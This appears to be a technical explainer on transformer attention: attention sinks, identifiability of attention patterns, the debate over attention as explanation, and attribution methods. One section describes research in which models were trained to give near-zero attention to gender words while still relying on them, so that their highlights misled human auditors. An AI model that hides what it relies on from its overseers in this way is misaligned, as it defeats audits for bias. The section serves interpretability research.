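*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks prevent *over-mixing*. Every attention layer blends the vectors at different positions, and with enough layers and a long enough text, the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Attention that goes to a sink adds very little to the blend. In one experiment, the researchers changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much this altered the vectors at other positions. The effect was much larger when they removed the start token.

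Others describe the sink as a substitute for a gate, a component that could directly reduce a head's output. If so, a model with real gates shouldn't need sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the receiving position. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The models also improved, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) dropping from 6.03 to 5.76 in one with 15 billion parameters.

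Sun and colleagues repeated the test with several kinds of gate. Gates that depended on the current vector reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 4.5%, with almost no change in perplexity. Gates with fixed settings reduced the share only to 42%. This is good evidence that the models were using sinks to decide, for each input, how much a head should add. It also shows that a model can do as well without sinks if it has another way to make that decision.

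The two accounts are partly compatible, since reducing a head's output also reduces mixing, but they differ on how text length affects sinks. Over-mixing should get worse in longer texts, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts and many in those trained on longer ones. Sun and colleagues found about as many sinks with a maximum length of 256 tokens as with 4,096. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help a model ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Their models had about 60 times as many parameters as the other study's small models, which may explain some of the difference.

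### What happens when the sink is removed

A sink token can change a head's output more than its own small contribution suggests, because the weight it receives is weight that other tokens don't get. Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.9 and two other tokens 0.05 each. The start token's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1, and the others have norms of 2, so the three contributions have lengths of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the start token, the softmax would give the other two a weight of 0.5 each, and each of their contributions would grow to a length of 1, ten times what it was.

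*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that the effect of removing the start token depended on how the model had been trained. The researchers trained small models with and without a start token fixed in the first position, then tested each on text with and without it.

| Start token in training | Start token in the test | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | Present | 90.8% | 2.69 |
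| Always first | Removed | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Not fixed in first place | Present | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Not fixed in first place | Removed | 65.2% | 2.70 |

The first model had learned to use one particular token as its sink, and it performed very badly when that token was removed. The other model used whatever token came first, so it still had a sink after the removal.

Removing a token is also different from removing the heads that attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the start token may be important to the whole model even though some of the heads that specialise in attending to it are expendable. Sinks seem to matter less in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several passes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking attention to the main sinks during generation lowers performance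 only slightly.

A large weight on the first token also doesn't prove that the token adds nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that the sink in models processing both images and text contains structured information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. Researchers should at least measure the norm of the token's contribution before dismissing a large weight as a sink.

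### Different patterns, same output

Even if all the transformed vectors are long, a head's output may not determine its attention pattern. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and that $W_O$ leaves them unchanged. Two quite different sets of weights give the same result:

$$0.2\times 0 + 0.6\times 1 + 0.2\times 2 = 1$$
$$0.4\times 0 + 0.2\times 1 + 0.4\times 2 = 1$$

The first pattern puts most of its weight on the middle token, and the second puts little there. The difference between them is (0.2, −0.4, 0.2). These numbers sum to zero, so the weights still sum to 1 after the change. Multiplying them by the values and adding the results gives 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the output doesn't change either. Every pattern of the form $(0.2+t,\ 0.6-2t,\ 0.2+t)$, with $t$ from −0.2 to 0.3, gives an output of 1, so the middle token's weight can be anywhere from 1 to 0 without affecting the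 output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives exist in real heads whenever the text is long enough. Let $n$ be the number of tokens that a position can attend to, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are their transformed vectors $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$. If $a$ is the row of attention weights, the head's output is $aT$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output alone exactly when

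$$(a+\delta)T = aT, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta T = 0$$

The changes that satisfy this equation form the *left null space* of $T$. It has $n-\mathrm{rank}(T)$ dimensions, where the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Every $f(x_j)$ comes from a value vector of $d_v$ numbers, so the rank can't exceed $d_v$. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some changes must have no effect on the output.

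The new weights also have to sum to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must sum to zero. This removes at most one more dimension, leaving at least $n-d_v-1$. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough $\delta$ in any of the remaining directions keeps them all positive.

In the example, $n=3$ and $d_v=1$, so the only direction left is the one that $t$ moves along. BERT-base has $d_v=64$. For a text of 128 tokens, the first step leaves at least 64 dimensions and the second at least 63, so each position in each head has infinitely many alternative patterns with exactly the same output. Everything later in the model would be the same too. In a model with a causal mask, early positions can attend to fewer tokens, so with $d_v=64$ the proof guarantees alternatives only from position 66 onwards.

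An attention pattern is *identifiable* if the head's output determines it uniquely. A pattern that isn't identifiable can still be recorded exactly during a run. But another pattern would have led to the same prediction, so the prediction alone is no reason to prefer the recorded pattern as its explanation. The next section describes how critics of attention-based explanations have searched for misleading alternatives.

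Measuring norms doesn't solve this problem. With the first pattern in the example, the three contributions are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and with the second they are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The middle token is the largest contributor in the first pattern but a minor one in the second.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. What is left is the *effective attention*:

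$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the left null space, and the projection is the part of $a$ that lies in it. In the example, both patterns have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives an output of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

These numbers are no longer shares of a whole, because they sum to 0.6 and can be negative. For example, if the first token's value were −1 instead of 0, the effective attention for the first pattern would be about (−0.13, 0.13, 0.27).

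Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT, using the same Wikipedia data as Kobayashi and colleagues. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as the texts got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention's peak on the separator disappeared in effective attention. In one head they examined closely, the largest remaining weight away from the diagonal linked two mentions of the same group of people 48 positions apart. They warn against reading much into a single example.

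By both methods, BERT's separator adds little. But effective attention can't show which attention pattern the model used. It is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that would produce the head's output from the transformed vectors, so every pattern that produces the same output from those vectors has the same effective attention. In the example, it gives the third token twice as much weight as the second, even when the head gave the second token three times as much as the third.

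### Which alternatives could the model produce?

The null-space proof treats attention weights as freely chosen, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many of the alternative patterns. Each score is a dot product of two vectors with $d_k$ numbers each, so the matrix of scores for all pairs of positions has rank at most $d_k$. To test an alternative pattern, one can take the logarithm of each weight, which gives the required scores up to a constant for each row, and check the rank of the resulting matrix.

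They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a small classifier with $d_k=64$. For each review, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative needed a score matrix with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

But random alternatives are the least likely to meet the rank limit, and a carefully chosen one might meet it. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, let the keys be 0, 1 and 0. A query of 1.10 gives the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and a query of −0.69 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The same keys allow both patterns, and both give an output of 1. With other keys, there may be no alternative. If the keys are 0, −0.51 and −0.92, a query of 1 gives weights of about (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and an output of 0.7, and no other query gives that output.

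Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, and may still not be unique. As a remedy, they propose shorter keys or longer value vectors. On ten text classification tasks, small models with these changes were about as accurate as ordinary ones or better. With value vectors of 512 numbers instead of 64, the null space stayed empty for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. These were single-layer models trained for simple tasks, so the results may not apply to large language models.

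### What later layers do with a contribution

A contribution also describes only a single layer. In the upper layers, $x_j$ mixes information from many tokens, so what position $j$ adds need not come from the token at $j$. The length of a contribution also doesn't show whether any later block uses it. In "Mary Paris who", the small head adds (0.851, 0) at position 3. If a later head's matrices read only the second number, this addition would not affect that head's output, however long it was.

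A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one added. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer adds extreme values to the first token, and these stay in the residual stream through most of the model. Sun and colleagues found that a feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. These are feed-forward outputs, but attention contributions go into the same running sum, so a later block could cancel them in the same way.

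A small contribution can also have a very large effect. Before the second layer's feed-forward block, the first token's vector is no larger than those of ordinary tokens. The block's output grows roughly with the square of how strongly its input points in one direction, and Sun and colleagues report that the attention blocks before it turn the first token's vector towards that direction. The feed-forward block then produces values in the thousands.

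## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Before the transformer, attention was usually a single layer on top of a network that read text word by word. Researchers often explained these networks' predictions by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. If a classifier labeled a film review negative and gave its largest weight to "waste", that word seemed to be the reason. In 2019, several papers disputed whether the highlighted words were responsible for the predictions.

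### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Highlighting "waste" is plausible because a human reader would probably point to the same word, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on that word.

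We can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how people react to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might believe that the highlighted words led to the prediction.

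### Jain and Wallace's argument

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights are not faithful explanations. They set two requirements:

1. Attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters to the prediction.
2. Different attention weights should lead to different predictions. If they don't, the alternative weights would explain the prediction equally well.

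They tested both on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word $t$. This vector can contain information from any other word in the text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and for a yes-or-no question the model computes the probability

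$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. There is only one set of weights for the whole text, and everything the model uses for its answer has to pass through this weighted sum. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the results.

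### Agreement with other measures

They compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the input at that word changes slightly. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the change in the output when they deleted the word and ran the model again.

They compared two rankings of the words using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Two unrelated rankings have a $\tau$ of about 0.

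| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions that need two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

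Where there are two numbers, they are the averages for the two classes. On 20 Newsgroups, the ranking of words by the LSTM's attention weights matched their ranking by gradients barely better than chance.

The comparison between encoders is probably the most informative part of this experiment. With the simple encoder, attention agreed fairly well with the gradients on every task. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement was weaker with the LSTM because it mixes information from the whole text into each $h_t$. A heat map still displays the weight on $h_t$ as if it were a weight on word $t$ alone.

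They also considered whether $\tau$ was low because long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out, except in natural language inference. They concede that attention might still agree with gradients and leave-one-out on the few most important words, and that neither of these measures is the ground truth.

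### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the rest of the model unchanged. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. In one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved the attention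 from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability stayed at 0.01.

The formula for $\hat y$ helps explain why this was so easy. Each word contributes one number, $v_t=\theta\cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the attention-weighted average of these numbers. Suppose a text has three words and the LSTM has spread the evidence across all of them, so the numbers are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Whatever the attention weights are, the average lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and the probability lies between 0.948 and 0.957.

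Now suppose that the encoder processes each word separately and the numbers are 6, 0 and 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is 3 and the probability is 0.953. Swapping the first two weights lowers the average to 1.5 and the probability to 0.818. The weights therefore affect this network's prediction, although they made almost no difference in the first network.

The alternative weights in the earlier null-space argument leave a head's output exactly the same. Jain and Wallace required only a similar final probability, which is a much weaker condition.

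Jain and Wallace's results had exceptions. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot. They think a few words in those records strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the model had to attend to them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing and directed their criticism at the second requirement.

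Their first objection is that a model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from those parameters and searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce these alternatives. Later work by Bhardwaj and colleagues on which patterns a head can compute supports this objection.

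Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. This works well if an explanation only has to be plausible, since several accounts of one decision can all be convincing. It is weaker if the explanation has to be faithful. The model did use the recorded weights, but if very different weights would have led to the same answer, the answer doesn't depend much on how the model distributed its attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring faithfulness makes sense for people who want to know how the inputs led to the output.

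They proposed four tests of their own, all on LSTM classifiers. The simplest was to train a model with uniform weights, so every word always gets the same attention. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of positive cases the model found. The maximum is 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
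| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

If a model performs as well with uniform attention, changing its attention weights would be expected to have little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore excluded the two news tasks. One of them, 20 Newsgroups, had produced some of Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. But the correlations were also modest on tasks where attention did help, such as IMDb (0.37) and Diabetes, so the case against attention as an explanation doesn't depend on the news tasks.

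In a second test, they retrained the same model with different random starting values to see how much the attention weights varied from this change alone. The weights varied little on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less unusual. This variation could mean that attention weights don't explain the predictions, or the networks might reach the same predictions in different ways, with each one's weights faithful to that network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that arguments for the first reading assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

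### Training an adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter next looked for alternative weights that a real model would produce. They trained a second LSTM to match the original's predictions on every text while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the original's, and the second rewards differences in attention. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention.

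Some adversarial models perform about as well as the original model with very different attention weights. On IMDb, one had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's, although their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. On most tasks, however, changing the attention weights moved predictions further from the original's than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. The exception was SST, where the weights could change almost without limit.

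In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights identify words that are useful to another model. They trained a small network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using weights taken from elsewhere.

| Source of the weights | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
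| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The small network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb and SST, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. But on Anemia, it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to a few telltale words in the positive cases, which made the original weights hard to replace, so the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original's on this task than on the others.

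These results are good evidence that ordinary training tends to put attention on words useful for the task. They are weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because the small network is a different model from the one whose decision needs explaining. The IMDb adversary, for example, classified reviews as well as the original did, but its attention weights would have misled anyone who read them as a list of important words.

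### Removing the most attended parts

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. It does not examine how those vectors relate to the original words.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) measured a vector's importance by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25 when the first vector is removed. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

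Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies less to this test. The model didn't compute the altered weights here either, but Serrano and Smith use them to find out how much the decision depended on one of the vectors, not as a rival explanation.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. Many had a hierarchical design, with a final attention layer over sentences. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect a sentence's importance. But in 84% to 90% of the test texts for the main hierarchical models, neither removal changed the model's decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because the final layer usually covered ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport may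 each be enough to identify the topic.

They then removed vectors one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should take few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often did better. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

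The encoder mattered a lot, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Serrano and Smith also used convolutional encoders, in which each word receives information only from its near neighbours, and encoder-free models, in which words don't mix at all before the attention layer. Decisions changed after fewer removals with the convolutional encoders, and after fewer still without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

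### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can compute misleading weights by itself. They chose a set $\mathcal I$ of words that the model was not supposed to attend to, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to its training:

$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

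The penalty is 0.69$\lambda$ if the chosen words receive half of the attention, but only 0.01$\lambda$ if they receive 1%. It depends on attention weights alone, so the model can avoid it and still use the words in some other way.

Pruthi and colleagues' models included BERT, which classifies a text from the final vector of its start token. The researchers blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words in every layer, so information about the chosen words could reach the start token only if that token attended to them directly.

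| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without them | Ordinary training: accuracy (attention) | With penalty: accuracy (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender of a person in a biography | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence | The review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

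The numbers in brackets are the average share of attention that the start token gave to the chosen words. In the last row, BERT was right about 91% of the time with almost no attention on the review. Without the review, it did no better than guessing, so it must have been using the review.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler models got around the penalty. An LSTM passes information about a pronoun to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set the attention to gender words to zero after training, the LSTM still identified the person's gender in over 99% of biographies. A model with no encoder can't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had got around the penalty by learning much longer vectors for gender words, which made up for their small attention weights. This is the same mismatch between weight and contribution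 that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, except that here the training encouraged it.

The experiment avoids the objection that the weights came from outside the model. It also shows that a model can use a word despite giving it a small weight, which matters to anyone who audits models for discrimination. But ordinary training doesn't include the experiment's penalty, so the result doesn't show that the weights of ordinary models are misleading.

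### What people make of the highlights

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students predictions from LSTM versions of the surgeon-or-physician model, with words highlighted by attention weight. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's weights, and none when they saw the penalised model's. Both models relied on gender to reach their accuracy of about 96%.

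The students also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the ordinary weights 3.00 and the penalised model's weights 2.67. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00 because it tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word. With only three participants, the exact numbers mean little, but the penalised model's weights are a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

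*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) uses "attention" to mean several methods for highlighting the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output, and doesn't test attention weights. Akula and Zhu assigned 180 people to nine groups. Eight groups saw explanations of how a network classified photographs of birds, each from a different method, and one group saw no explanations. The five groups that saw highlighted regions were no better than the group without explanations at judging when the classifier would be right. Explanations based on concepts or on what would have changed the classifier's answer worked better.

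Akula and Zhu assumed that the highlights were faithful, so they didn't test whether attention is faithful. Their results suggest that even a faithful heat map may not help people much.

### From one attention layer to many

These experiments mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention layer, and not all of their arguments carry over to large language models.

The argument about mixing is stronger for transformers, because every layer mixes information between tokens again. A transformer also has many sets of attention weights to display instead of one. GPT-2 small computes 144 attention patterns for each text, so anyone who uses them to highlight words has to select or combine them.

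Wiegreffe and Pinter explained the results on the news tasks by suggesting that the models didn't need attention. This explanation is weaker for transformers, because their LSTM could carry information between words without attention and a transformer can't. A transformer may not need a particular head, but it needs attention whenever the answer depends on other tokens.

The objection to treating attention weights as independent parts still holds. Earlier heads in a transformer also affect where later heads attend, so an experimenter who changes the attention weights in one layer has to decide whether to let later attention patterns change too.

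Simple summaries of attention have done badly in recent tests on language models. *Noiser* (2025) scored ten methods for identifying important input tokens, using six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On a benchmark called LongRA, last-layer attention averaged 0.47. Covering up tokens and measuring the effect scored 3.01, and multiplying the input by its gradient scored 2.40. Attention's score varied from 1.91 for one small Qwen model to slightly below zero for the next larger one.

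These figures may be unreliable. They come from the designers of a competing method, which had the highest score. For eight of the ten methods, the scores for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Faithfulness scores of this kind can also be misleading. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that partly erase the input according to each token's importance score. Suppose a test keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives every token 0.9 would keep about 90% of the text and leave the model's answer mostly intact, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens. The paper proposes adjusting the importance scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

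### Tests with a known answer

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) by constructing cases where they knew which text the model had used. They might give a model a passage saying that the football club Newport County is based in Ankara, then ask where the club is based. The model would answer "Newport" from memory, so if it answers "Ankara", the answer almost certainly came from the passage. A good explanation should highlight the passage, and preferably the word "Ankara".

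One study tested four methods of identifying which parts of the supplied text a model had used, on five language models. Plain attention was inaccurate in most situations. The study's own method, which uses attention from heads that matter for using the supplied text, was the best in every type of test. All the methods got worse as the text got longer. When there were two passages, both attention methods tended to favour the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used.

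Integrated gradients, a widely used gradient method, also performed poorly. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first requirement for language models, because disagreement with a gradient measure is weaker evidence against attention if that measure is unreliable. The result doesn't affect their comparison with leave-one-out, and it may not extend to the simple gradients they used, which differ from integrated gradients.

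### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also found that the choice of heads matters. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

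Their method, AT2, gives every head a learned coefficient. If $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to a piece of text $s$, totalled over its tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer, the estimated influence of $s$ is

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Suppose one head gives two sentences attention of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A simple average ranks the second sentence higher, by 0.40 to 0.35. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 ranks the first sentence higher, by 0.55 to 0.16.

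To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random parts of many training texts and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They fitted the coefficients to predict these changes. The same coefficients work for new texts without more deletions. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that make many deletions for every text, and several times more efficient. Averaging the heads without learned coefficients was often quite inaccurate.

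This is the strongest evidence here that attention weights contain useful information about which tokens influenced an answer. However, the researchers could rely on the weights only after using deletions to find out which heads to trust. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly treats attention plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening on the heads.

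AT2 also adds up the influence of separate pieces of text, which can give wrong predictions when the pieces repeat each other. If two sentences both contain the answer, deleting either one alone may change nothing, while deleting both changes the answer. Adding two fixed scores can't predict all three results.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention weights of individual heads to predict the effect of blocking attention to parts of an image. The method learns from cases where the model's final answer was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation method should work for wrong answers too, so this one also needs testing on the model's mistakes.

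## Two ways a token can matter: the content moved and the choice of route

A token can affect an attention head by contributing content to its output or by changing the attention weights, including those on other tokens. For instance, a question word can determine which name a head attends to without adding anything to the head's output. Using attention weights to explain a prediction can miss this second effect, because it treats each weight as a measure of how much the head depends on one token.

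For one head at one receiving position, let $v_j=f(x_j)$ be the transformed vector of source position $j$, $s_j$ its score before the softmax, and $a_j$ its attention weight. The head's output is $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$. A token has an effect *through values* if it changes this sum while the weights stay the same, and *through the pattern* if it changes the weights.

### Deriving the two terms

Suppose a small change in the input changes each vector by $dv_j$ and each score by $ds_j$. The product rule gives

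$$do=\sum_j a_j\,dv_j+\sum_j v_j\,da_j$$

Differentiating the softmax gives

$$da_j=a_j\Big(ds_j-\sum_k a_k\,ds_k\Big)$$

A token therefore gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average rise. Substituting this into the second sum, and using $\sum_j a_jv_j=o$, we get

$$do=\underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,dv_j}_{\text{through values}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-o)\,ds_j}_{\text{through the pattern}}$$

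The first term is the change in the output when the content changes and the shares don't. The second term contains the factor $v_j-o$ because extra weight on token $j$ moves the output towards $v_j$ and away from the current average. If $v_j$ already equals the average, a small change in its score doesn't change the output. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the second term is zero.

Changing a source token's key alters only that token's score, but changing the query at the receiving position can alter every score at once.

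If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and −1, their weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.762. If the second token changes so that its score becomes 4 but its value stays at −1, the weights swap and the output becomes −0.762.

An analysis that holds the attention pattern fixed predicts no change, because neither value has changed. The formula predicts 0.119 × (−1 − 0.762) × 4 = −0.84, which has the right sign but is only a little more than half of the actual change of −1.52. The estimate is too small because it assumes the output keeps falling at its initial rate of 0.21 per unit of score, whereas the rate rises to 0.5 when the two scores are equal and then falls back to 0.21.

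### Tokens that matter only through the pattern

In the small head from the first section, the question word only selects what the head reads. Its own value is zero, whether it is "who" or "where". Changing "Mary Paris who" to "Mary Paris where" still moves the first number of the output from 0.851 to −0.851, entirely through the attention pattern. A method that measures contributions would credit "Mary" in the first run and "Paris" in the second, and would give the question word no credit in either.

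A token can also matter just by competing for weight, as attention sinks do. Suppose the scores are again 2 and 0 but the values are 1 and 0. The second token contributes zero whatever its weight, but raising its score to 4 lowers the output from 0.881 to 0.119.

Sometimes two tokens matter together although neither seems to matter alone. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If the first token's score drops, its weight shifts to the second and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores drop. The formula does not capture this joint effect either, since $v_j-o$ is zero for both tokens. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the table uses scores of 10, 10 and 0, which give almost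 the same weights.

| Change | Predicted with the pattern fixed | Predicted by the formula | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two tokens (values 1 and −1) rises in score from 0 to 4 | 0 | −0.84 | −1.52 |
| "who" becomes "where" | 0 | −0.63 | −1.70 |
| Competitor with a value of 0 rises in score from 0 to 4 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| Two tokens with the same value both fall in score from 10 to −10 | 0 | −0.0005 | −1.00 |

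Edin and colleagues call the last case *attention self-repair*. They looked for it among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models and found it in every input, with averages from 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each separately.

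### When content becomes part of a route

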